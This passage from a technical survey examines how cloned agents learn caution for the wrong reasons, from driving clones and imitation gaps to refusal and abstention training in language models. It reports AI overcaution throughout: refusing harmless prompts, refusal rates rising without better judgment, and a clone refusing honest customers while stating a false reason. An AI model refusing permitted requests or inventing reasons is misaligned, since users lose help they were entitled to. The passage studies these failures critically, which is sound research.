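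Ross and colleagues recommend preference training because it made their model less overcautious on a different test, the Berkeley benchmark. Adding abstention examples lowered call accuracy there from 62.2 to 57.5 percent, while the preference-trained version scored 62.5. This seems to contradict their confusion tables, in which preference training led to fewer correct calls. The difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on particular phrasings tend to favor them in a multiple-choice test. The preference-trained model did considerably better when GPT-4 Turbo judged its free responses.

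The comparison doesn't isolate the training objective either. The preference data also included pairs in which both responses were tool calls and one had a wrong or missing detail. These pairs may have preserved the model's ability to call tools.

More recent results do not show a general advantage for preference training. Kovalenko and Redchych continued training their cleaned-mix model with preference pairs and compared it with a control that got more cloning instead. The preference version correctly made no call in 69.2 percent of unsuitable cases, compared with 77.5 percent for the control. The largest group of pairs marked a call as right and a stock refusal as wrong, which probably explains why the preference version scored lower. When they trained a version to suppress only those stock refusals, its score fell to 36.2 percent. Preference training can make a model more or less restrained,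 depending on which response the pairs favor.

Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for deciding correctly whether to act. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 69.4 to 80.8 percent on the test by Ross and colleagues. Without a separate reward for choosing correctly between calling a tool and the alternatives, the score reached only 72.5 percent. Most of the gain thus came from feedback on whether a call was right, which a cloned model has to infer from examples.

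### Tracing abstention to particular examples

If the content of the examples matters so much, it would be useful to know which ones teach a model to abstain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for them in the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. The estimate for an example *z* is

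$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where *L*(*z*) is the log loss on that example and *f* is the average log-probability that the model gives to suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which the researchers had to approximate. A positive value predicts that more weight on the example will make abstention likelier.

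In one experiment, models were retrained after the 2.5 percent of training data at each end of an influence ranking was either deleted or given double weight. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way. Other weights did not produce a steady trend. This is evidence against reweighting a few influential examples, but not against reweighting every abstention. Many of the selected examples were confident answers to questions that called for an abstention, and changing their weight does not supply the missing abstention.

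Luo and colleagues got much better results when they kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with abstentions. The largest model then abstained on 63 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 47 percent. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples raised the figure to only 50 percent. However, the share of abstentions that were warranted fell from 77 to 68 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 70 percent, so the change is an improvement only if a wrong answer is worse than a needless abstention. Rewriting answers also departs from cloning, because the developer replaces what the expert did with what the expert should have done.

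In some cases a model needs very little new data because it can already recognize when to abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, worked with models that often noted a missing fact in their written reasoning and then made it up. They trained each model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that had been instructed to abstain from unanswerable questions. The only training problem was to find the price of a phone call without the initial rate. After ten updates, a model with 4 billion parameters handled 86 percent of unanswerable questions correctly, up from 47 percent. With training on about 1,100 mixed problems, it handled 77 percent correctly. Needless abstentions rose from zero to 3.2 percent of answerable questions.

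When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the problem, training on it produced no gain, so the gain depended on the missing fact. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, however, the larger set worked better than the single problem. The method also differs from cloning because the frozen copy supplies probabilities for every word the model might write, including in its reasoning, while a record of one expert abstention supplies only that response. A clone trained on that record alone could fit it perfectly by always abstaining.

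## Does the clone hold back for the same reasons as the expert?

The log loss favors any cue that predicts the expert's abstentions, whether or not it helped cause them. A clone can therefore learn a cue that accompanied the expert's reason instead of the reason, as the refund clone did when it declined every photograph. Researchers call this causal confusion.

### The brake light and the pedestrian

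*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera in a car records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes for a pedestrian, but a clone can predict most of the braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian. The clone drives better if engineers mask the dashboard in the images, even though it then has less information.

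Suppose a 100-second recording, divided into 1,000 steps, contains one stop, in which the driver brakes for 30 steps. The brake light shows whether the brake was on at the previous step. A clone that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver on 998 steps. It misses the first step of braking, when the driver decides to stop, and brakes for one extra step at the end. When the clone drives, it never brakes, because the light stays off until it does.

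Testing the clone on new recordings of the same driver would not expose the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too. De Haan and colleagues showed this with a simple car-on-a-hill task, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two clones with the same design and demonstrations, but gave only one of them the expert's previous action. In the games, this was a number in the corner of the screen. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clones given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the others but scored lower.

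De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a driving game. A clone given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but it averaged 6.49 collisions in testing, compared with 3.38 for the other.

Their remedy was to train one network that could act with any combination of its inputs hidden. If *G* is a list of *n* ones and zeros, the policy is

$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\; G)$$

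where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a zero hides that input. There are 2ⁿ such lists, and each is a guess about which inputs the expert responds to. After training with random lists, the researchers ran the policy with different ones, recorded the score of each run, and fitted a linear model to find which inputs raised it. In the hill task and Hopper, this identified the right inputs within tens of runs and recovered most of the lost performance.

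However, the recordings don't contain the scores. The researchers also tried asking the expert about situations where the guesses disagreed, which worked on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. They had planted the misleading cue themselves. The method also works best when each input carries either a cause or a misleading cue, which isn't true of raw images. Someone who already knows the causal structure may not need the search. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition on a diagram of causes under which cloning can match the expert's performance.

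*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) instead attributes such failures to covariate shift, in which the clone's own actions change what it sees next. It accepts the causal explanation only where the expert acted on something hidden from the clone. Both explanations fit the brake light example, because the clone uses the wrong cue and the cue stops working once the clone is driving. The choice between them matters mainly for the remedy. If the pedestrian is visible to the clone, recordings from the situations the clone gets into could correct it, but if the expert's reason is hidden, more data of the same kind will not help.

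### Repeating the last action

A clone can make the same mistake without a dashboard light. If it sees the last few moments as well as the present one, it can often infer the expert's previous action and predict that the expert will repeat it. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). In their example, a driver brakes at every step until a red light turns green, then accelerates. Repeating the previous action is correct at every step but one, yet a clone that does so stays stopped after the light turns green.

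Researchers tested the idea on six simulated robots. The clones received no velocity data, so they had to infer motion using the previous observation. The researchers then measured how well a second network could predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth as large for the clone as for the expert. The more a clone repeated itself, the worse it tended to perform, and some clones of a running robot never started moving.

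Wen and colleagues discouraged copying by training the clone against an adversary, a network trained to recover the previous action from the clone's internal representation. The adversary also receives the current action, so the clone can keep information the two actions share. They combined this with a limit on how much information the representation could carry. The average reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. On a simulated humanoid it rose only from 565 to 671, far below the expert's 4,963.

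With the adversary alone, the Hopper clone had about ten times the error of an ordinary clone in predicting the expert's recorded actions, but it earned more than twice the reward. A developer who chose between them by prediction error would have kept the ordinary clone, which was the copycat. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement when the clone worked from camera images, which limits the method's use for cars and many robots.

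### Cars that stopped and never restarted

A car's own speed is another misleading cue. In driving recordings, a car that is stopped at one step is nearly always stopped at the next, so low speed predicts that the car will not accelerate. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found that their clones sometimes stopped, such as at a red light, and did not start again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

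Codevilla and colleagues trained clones to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an expert program with full knowledge of the simulated town. The clones received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. The researchers counted a failure as inertia if the car made no attempt to move for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data, and in most tests the best clone had trained on only 10 hours. The researchers attribute this to extra hours mostly repeating common behavior, which makes the rare moments that would correct the clone a smaller part of the data.

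Hiding the speed would cause other problems, because the clone needs it to judge whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed as well, so that it would pick up visible signs such as a clear road or a green light. Some cars still got stuck, but the change raised the success rate in a new town with new weather from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic, the rate rose only from 54 to 56 percent.

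Chance affected the clones' caution too. Of two clones trained on the same recordings with different random seeds, one was more likely to hit other vehicles, and the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. The expert's restraint cannot explain the difference, because both clones copied the same expert.

### Whether knowing the causes gets the car moving

Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues tried to make the clone respond only to causes. Their system, described in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), compresses an overhead view of nearby vehicles into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help predict the car's speed, a test known as Granger causality. Only two variables passed, both concerning the car in front, and the system sets its speed from them. The table compares the system with an existing imitation method and two altered versions of itself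 on 100 trips in the town used for training.

| System | Trips that ended stuck | Trips that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Existing imitation method | 40% | 25% |
| Two selected variables | 6% | 14% |
| All 128 variables | 4% | 18% |
| Variables that each mix several features | 77% | 4% |

The system did much better than the existing method, but selecting causes doesn't explain why its cars kept moving, since the version with all 128 variables got stuck slightly less often. Selection helped more when the researchers adapted both versions to a new town with only 100 samples, where the total failure rate was 29 percent with selection and 38 percent without. The car in the last row had the fewest collisions because it was usually stationary, so collisions alone are a poor measure of restraint.

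The two selected variables may not be the expert's reasons either. Samsami and colleagues left the state of traffic lights out of the speed predictor's inputs because, in their busy towns, there was usually a car ahead at the lights. A clone that stops only for the car ahead will seem to obey red lights in traffic but will not stop for one on an empty road.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained the clone directly on the reasons for stopping. The first stage of their network predicts separately whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. A second stage uses its output to steer, accelerate and brake. During training, a stop/go loss penalizes errors in these predictions, using labels from the simulator. Removing that loss cut the success rate in regular traffic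 from 90 to 56 percent under training conditions, and from 58 to 24 percent in a new town with new weather.

The full network also got stuck less often than a version without the first stage, in 1 percent of trips on empty streets instead of 17 percent. Traffic-light violations fell from 38 to 14 percent. A clone that had only become readier to move would have run more red lights, so the two improvements together suggest that it learned something about when to stop. Pedestrian collisions in dense traffic did not improve, ending 18 percent of trips with the full network and 16 percent without the first stage, but a car that doesn't get stuck or hit other vehicles may meet more pedestrians.

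Cultrera and colleagues also examined 50 trips in which the car still got stuck at a traffic light. In 56 percent of the cases where the light was green, the most similar image features in the training data came from red lights. In those cases, the car may have been stopping for the right reason but misreading the light. If so, it needs better vision rather than another change to the stop/go training.

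### Driving and robot policies in 2025 and 2026

The problem is still common. *LEAD* (2025) describes imitation as the standard approach to end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. It also reports that a clone given too little information about the intended route learns to steer towards the goal point. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that end-to-end systems still rely too heavily on the car's own motion, and that processing the scene and the car's motion separately reduced this reliance.

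Developers can also let the car practice after cloning. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), reinforcement learning in a simulator improved collision and completion rates across 1,000 test scenes. Practice lets the car experience the consequences of its own stops, which recordings cannot do, but better overall results don't show whether it stops for the expert's reasons.

Hiding the misleading input does not always work. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the developers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

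Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, had more success with a robot that adds a learned correction to the output of a fixed model. The correction is the operator's action minus the model's action. They prove that if the correcting network receives the model's action as an input and can represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. They therefore left the model's action out of the network's inputs. With two hours of human data, the full system raised the success rate for inserting a plug from 10 to 53.3 percent. But they say that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from the expensive option of asking the expert for more labels, and that no fix for one form has been shown to work on another.

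### Refusals and tool calls that follow the wrong cue

Language models can refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes safe questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and unsafe questions for contrast. OR-Bench, published in 2024, has a much larger set of harmless prompts that models were likely to refuse.

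A misleading cue can also make a model act when it should decline. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but the request supplies values for its title and region fields. The researchers built 5,050 such cases, in which the request fits the tool's fields but the tool cannot do the job, and tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

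When requests were paired with tools at random, no model called the wrong tool more than 0.16 percent of the time. When the request fitted the tool's fields, the rate was between 10.5 and 41.9 percent. Adding more fields that the request could fill raised it to as much as 90.4 percent. To check that the fit caused the calls, one field was replaced with another that the request did not fill. Wrong calls fell by 58 percent for one model and 83 percent for another, although the tool was just as useless as before.

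Liu, Lin and colleagues did not trace the habit to cloning, and their main results come from small models without written reasoning. But fine-tuning data could easily teach it. If the examples of declining come from randomly mismatched tools, the request will seldom fit the tool's fields, and a clone can learn to check the fields instead of the tool's purpose. This may be why near-miss examples taught Kovalenko and Redchych's model to decline unsuitable tools, while examples with a missing tool did not. Liu, Lin and colleagues also cut the errors by 80 percent by adjusting the model's internal processing, without reducing its general ability to use tools.

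### More refusals without better judgment

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested whether training a model to refuse also teaches it to recognize missing evidence. They used three models that accept images, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, for instance because the question had a false premise or was too vague. The 10,000 training examples shared no images with the test.

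The original models refused 14 to 35 percent of the questions. After supervised fine-tuning they refused 88 to 95 percent, and after ORPO, a form of preference training, they refused 84 to 94 percent. Another language model judged the replies and separately marked those that both refused and tried to answer, such as a statement that the picture doesn't show a price, followed by a suggested price. In the worse of two test conditions, 18 to 31 percent of each fine-tuned model's replies were mixed, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the original models. Refusals still increased when the mixed replies were left out.

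As a control, the researchers asked each model to describe each of the 176 test images, and no model refused. Scores on a general test of image understanding also showed no detectable change. These results rule out a model that refuses everything, but a model that had learned to refuse every specific question about an image and still describe images on request would pass the first control. A stricter control would be to ask each model the same question about two images, only one of which contains the answer.

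Suresh and colleagues also increased refusals without any training. They took the average difference in a model's internal activity between questions it refused and questions it answered, then added that difference to its activity as it processed new questions. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 percentage points in all 21 comparisons. The images and questions had not changed, so a higher refusal rate alone is a weak sign that a model has detected that evidence is missing.

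### Whether stated reasons help

If a clone learns the wrong reason, an obvious remedy is to put the expert's reasons in the training data. The stop/go loss did this for driving, with good results, but it used accurate labels for both stopping and going, and the network had to predict them as a separate output. In a language model's training data, by contrast, a reason is normally just more text to predict.

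Suppose the expert writes a reason *r* and then a decision *a*. The log loss on the whole response splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{1}{\pi(r, a \mid x)} = \log \frac{1}{\pi(r \mid x)} + \log \frac{1}{\pi(a \mid x, r)}$$

The clone easily learns to write "decline" after "this receipt has been altered", because the expert nearly always does. Whether it learns to check receipts depends on how it predicts the reason. If all 50 altered receipts are photographs, and the expert writes the same sentence each time, the clone can write that sentence whenever it sees a photograph. It will then refuse honest customers who send photographs, and give them a false reason.

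Specific reasons are harder to fake. Suppose the expert names the altered part of each receipt, and there are five possible parts, each altered equally often. A clone that only notices photographs can do no better than give each part a probability of one fifth, which adds log 5, or about 1.61, to its loss per refusal and about 80 over the 50 refusals. A clone that finds the alteration avoids this added loss, so training now favors looking at the receipt. The clone might still decide by the file type and look for a suspicious detail afterwards. Putting the reason before the decision makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

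Results from language models offer some evidence that clones copy reasons as text. Kovalenko and Redchych's model gave a false reason when it denied having its tools, while Li and Gu's models often stated a good reason to abstain and answered anyway. In the image experiments, the original models' stated reasons also depended on the layout of the prompt. When Suresh and colleagues moved an instruction about refusing from before the question to after it, 21 to 32 percent of replies switched between answering and refusing or gave a different kind of reason.

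To measure how much true reasons add, researchers could train one clone on refusals without reasons, another on the same refusals with the expert's reasons, and a third with those reasons shuffled among the refusals, then test all three on honest photographs and altered PDFs. If the shuffled reasons helped as much as the true ones, the benefit would come from something other than their content, such as the extra text.

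## Should a clone hold back exactly where its expert did?

A clone can be wrong to abstain exactly when its expert did, because the right amount of caution often depends on what the agent itself knows and can do. Suppose an expert gets 100 questions, answers the 90 it knows and declines the other 10. The clone knows the answers to 60 of the 90 the expert answered and 5 of the 10 the expert declined. If it copies the expert's pattern perfectly, it guesses on 30 questions and declines 5 it could have answered.

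This clone does best by answering 65 questions and declining 35. That matches the expert's choice on only 65 of the 100 questions, so agreement with the expert is again a misleading score.

Copying an expert's restraint goes wrong when the expert's choice depended on their own knowledge or skill. Some restraint doesn't depend on either. Anyone handling an altered receipt should refuse it, and an assistant should check before deleting a shared folder however much it knows.

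Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, points out that a clone asks questions as often as its expert did rather than as often as it needs to. People seldom ask about common-sense facts because they know them, so a clone that lacks those facts will also seldom ask. It will in effect guess the missing fact and act as confidently as a person who knew it, giving the user no sign that it guessed. A clone that knows more than its expert will collect information it doesn't need, which Gao considers less dangerous.

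### When the expert never needs to check

An imitation gap is the loss that arises when the expert acted on information the clone does not have. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a set of doors in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. In a four-door version, the first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which an agent has to learn by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give −2.

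The expert knows which door gives 2 points and opens it. The expert's choices among the three free doors look random without that knowledge, so the clone picks at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. An agent without the expert's knowledge should avoid those doors and enter the code for a guaranteed 1 point. The expert never has a reason to do that, so the recordings contain no example of it.

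Weihs and colleagues prove that this averaging is general. If *s* is everything the expert sees and *o* is the part the clone sees, a clone that can represent any policy based on *o* learns

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(a \mid s) \mid o\right]$$

where π_E is the expert's policy. As with the yellow lights, the clone learns the expert's average behavior over situations that look alike to it.

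Reinforcement learning after cloning may not fix this. The clone would have to stop opening the free doors and then guess the code, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Weihs and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the expert's action from what the clone can see. The clone imitates the expert where that network predicts well and learns from rewards where it predicts badly, because there the expert was probably using hidden information. This method did better on a range of simulated tasks than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or fixed combinations of the two, but it needs a reward signal during training.

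In the main example of *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Finding the gold scores 10, meeting the tiger scores −100, and listening at the doors scores −1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A clone doesn't know, but it copies the expert and doesn't listen either, so it opens a door at random and averages about −45. An agent that listened first, and always heard correctly, would average about 9.

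Their method has three steps. First, it infers what the expert was trying to achieve. It starts with a prior (a range of possible rewards and how plausible each one is) and updates it using the demonstrations, while allowing for the expert's extra knowledge. For example, if the expert always opens the door with the gold, the method infers that the expert prefers gold to tigers. Second, the developer adds a prior for the penalty for listening, because that penalty can't be inferred from recordings in which nobody listens. Third, the agent practices in a simulator and learns the policy with the highest expected reward, given that it doesn't know where the tiger is.

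The developer's estimate can be rough in this example, since listening is worthwhile at any penalty below about 55. In the experiments, agents trained this way checked first when there was an imitation gap and still learned to act optimally from the demonstrations when there was none. However, the method needs a simulator, a known set of features that the reward can depend on, and someone to identify which actions count as checking. Identifying those actions might be difficult in the case of a fruit-picking robot. A person may reach for a fruit that looks ripe, feel that it is hard, and leave it on the branch. A robot with no sense of touch would do better to turn the fruit and look at it from all sides, which a person has no need to demonstrate.

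### When the clone has less skill

A clone may need to act more cautiously than its expert even when it sees everything the expert saw. Leo Gao gives the example of an agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than its expert. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, the agent will copy the expert and use it too rarely.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a broader argument in *Against mimicry*, an undated essay on the website Arbital. A system that copies its user is appealing because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. Christiano thinks this assurance fails when the machine can't match the person's performance. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

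The robot can't stack the blocks in three seconds, as the person does when they succeed, so it can resemble the person more closely only by failing more often. By many measures, such as the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing, the best imitation fails every time. The useful behavior is to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

A behavioral clone might fail somewhat differently, because it predicts one action at a time rather than choosing among whole attempts. It would more likely send the person's quick movements to an arm that can't carry them out. Either way, the recordings contain no slow stacking, so the clone has no example of the caution it needs.

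In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests changing the demonstrations. The person still has to complete the task, but tries to do it the way the machine would. The machine tries to imitate the person, and an evaluator program tries to tell them apart. In the block example, the person would learn to take ten seconds, and the machine could then copy the slow stack. This works only if the person and the machine can both do the task in the same way.

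Recording people who operate the robot by remote control achieves some of this, since the operator has to work within the limits of the robot's arm. But an operator who can see the table directly may still see things the robot's cameras miss.

### Schulman's argument about guessing

The most important difference between a language model and the people it imitates is often which facts they know. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that fine-tuning a model on answers that people write can teach it to make things up. Goldberg (2023) restates and extends the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

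If the model already knows the answer in a training example, the example teaches it to use its knowledge. If it doesn't know the answer, it may memorize that one fact, which is harmless but not very useful. But developers want a model to generalize from its examples, and this one generalizes into a habit of giving plausible answers without knowing them. When the training answer is "I don't know" but the model does know, the example teaches it to withhold what it knows. In the example with 100 questions, the 30 guesses are the first kind of mismatch and the 5 needless abstentions are the second.

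Goldberg concludes that supervised training can't avoid the problem, because the people who write the answers don't know what the model knows. Reinforcement learning can, because invented answers tend to be wrong and so score poorly over time. But a model that never says "I don't know" gives the trainer no abstentions to reward, so it may first need some supervised examples of abstaining.

Commenters on Goldberg's post raised two good objections. First, fine-tuning that can change all of a model's parameters might teach it the missing facts. Second, in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, versions with only supervised fine-tuning made things up less often than versions also trained with reinforcement learning.

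### What the experiments show about guessing

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on the first objection. The researchers asked a Google model, PaLM 2-S, each question many times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned it on sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions.

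A model trained only on facts it didn't already know answered 37.5 percent of test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, but only 25.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. On the questions the original model answered most reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. These drops are a good reason not to fine-tune for too long on new facts. They are weaker evidence for Schulman's explanation, because a wrong answer about a familiar fact looks more like forgetting than a new habit of guessing.

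Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the facts in the training set were unknown, this cut wrong answers from 57 percent of test questions to about 22 percent. Correct answers also fell, from 43 percent to about 36 percent.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, ran an experiment much like the 100-question example. They gave trivia questions to two LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They kept each model's correct answers and replaced its wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own edited answers or the larger model's, for one to five passes through the data.

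The small model gave 125 percent more wrong answers on average when it learned from the larger model's set than when it learned from its own, which Wee and Baghdadi take as confirmation of the argument. Their counts support it less clearly, because correct answers rose by the same number as wrong ones. Out of about 17,500 test questions, wrong answers rose from an average of 704 to 1,491 and correct answers from 7,043 to 7,830, so the small model answered about 1,570 more questions in total. The version trained on its own set must therefore have been declining many questions that it could have answered correctly.

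The larger model's set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which could have made the small model more likely to answer any question. To test this, researchers could keep the number of "I don't know" examples the same in both sets and change only which questions get that answer.

### Matching the training answers to the model's knowledge

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide stronger evidence because they held the number of refusals constant. They started with about 3,500 human-written answers from a public dataset and split each answer into separate claims. A separate language model wrote five questions about each claim, and the 4-billion-parameter model they planned to train answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of the five questions drew a supporting answer and at most two drew a contradicting one.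 They then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

The main comparison used three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in how many of the answers' factual claims the model had already learned. After training, each version of the model was asked to write short biographies of 500 people.

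| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused, of 500 | Supported claims in the other biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The number of refusals in the training data can't explain the difference, because it was the same each time. A likely explanation is that refusals teach a model where its knowledge ends only if the other examples stay within that knowledge. When the training data also includes answers to questions that the model can't answer, there is no consistent difference between the questions it should answer and those it should refuse. Becker and colleagues mention forgetting as a rival explanation for errors after fine-tuning, but forgetting would not obviously make a model refuse less.

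For the biographies, a set with 50 percent known claims was hardly better than one with none. The three sets' answers differed somewhat in length, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

The extra caution had drawbacks. In a separate comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained on rewritten answers made about half as many supported claims in its biographies, 2,561 instead of 5,061. On a test with questions about invented concepts, it refused 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 44 percent, but the share of its refusals that were warranted fell from 79 to 71 percent. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, most of them requests for creative writing, where a lack of factual knowledge is seldom a reason to refuse.

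### Rewarding abstention according to what the model knows

R-Tuning is a simpler way to match abstentions to the learner. Developers test the model on the training questions, replace the answers it is unsure of with "I don't know", and fine-tune it on the result. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares R-Tuning with several forms of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the factual questions in Natural Questions.

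| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed rewards: 1 correct, 0 abstained, −1 wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

R-Tuning cut wrong answers by two thirds but also lost many correct ones. It did much worse on multiple-choice science questions, which were not in its training data. The original model got 82 percent of them right, while the R-Tuning version abstained on 88 percent and got 10 percent right. It seems to have learned to abstain in general, even though its training labels were based on what it knew. KARL got 80 percent right on the same questions.

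KARL measures the model's knowledge during training. For each question, the model produces a group of answers. If at least one is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer. It then rewards correct answers and penalizes both wrong answers and abstentions. If none is correct, it rewards abstaining. The reward therefore changes as the model improves.

In the first half of training, the model can fall into what Gao, Huang and colleagues call the abstention trap. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each response against the others in its group. At the start, many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, so abstaining scores relatively well. With fixed rewards and small batches, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. KARL avoids this by rewarding only correct answers on half of the questions in the first stage. When the researchers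 did this for all of the questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

KARL gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the original model. Compared with training that never rewarded abstention, it lost 13.6 points of correct answers and avoided 27 points of wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about half as bad as a needless abstention. Its test of knowledge is also generous, since a single lucky guess in a group is enough to make KARL penalize abstaining on that question.

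A reward can also favor or penalize "I don't know" based on the question alone. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on answerable questions and on questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also identified what was missing. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1.

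The trained model handled unanswerable questions much better and kept its performance on answerable ones. This approach suits questions that nobody could answer from the information given. But for the 30 questions the expert can answer and the clone can't, this reward would favor guessing, because a wrong answer scores better than abstaining.

### Refusal examples and refusal rewards in a search agent

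*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared cloned refusals with several kinds of reward in the same agent. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts, first learned by cloning 5,000 searches by a larger model. In some versions, 10, 20 or 30 percent of these examples were searches the larger model had ended with a refusal. The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and averaged the results.

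| Training | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, no refusals | 53.0% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Cloning, 10% refusals | 52.5% | 10.9% | 36.6% |
| Cloning, 20% refusals | 51.2% | 13.1% | 35.7% |
| Cloning, 30% refusals | 50.5% | 10.7% | 38.8% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning with no reward for refusing | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| The same, with a fixed reward of 0.2 for refusing | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
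| The same, with a fixed reward of 0.8 for refusing | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a reward tied to the agent's success rate | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The first refusal examples helped, but tripling their share had almost no effect on how often the agent refused. In the tool-calling experiments by Lin and colleagues, by contrast, more examples of declining made the model decline more often. One possible reason is that the larger model refused when its own search had failed, which a smaller model can't easily predict from the question.

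When the researchers skipped cloning and began with reinforcement learning, an agent given a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing and 1 for a correct answer refused 99.9 percent of the time and answered nothing correctly. The abstention trap probably explains why such a small reward had such a large effect. GRPO rescales rewards within each group of 16 attempts, so if one attempt is a refusal and the other 15 are wrong, a refusal worth 0.05 gets as much credit as one worth 1. After cloning, the agent could already find some correct answers, and fixed rewards between 0.2 and 0.8 led to refusal rates of 24 to 44 percent.

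Adding unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning also had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30 percent of the training set, an agent that started without cloning refused 52 percent of the test questions, while one that started with cloning refused less than 2 percent.

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, AWA-RL, pays more for a refusal when the agent is unlikely to succeed. They first run a version of the agent that never abstains and estimate its probability *p* of answering each training question correctly. The basic reward for refusing that question is then

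$$r = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

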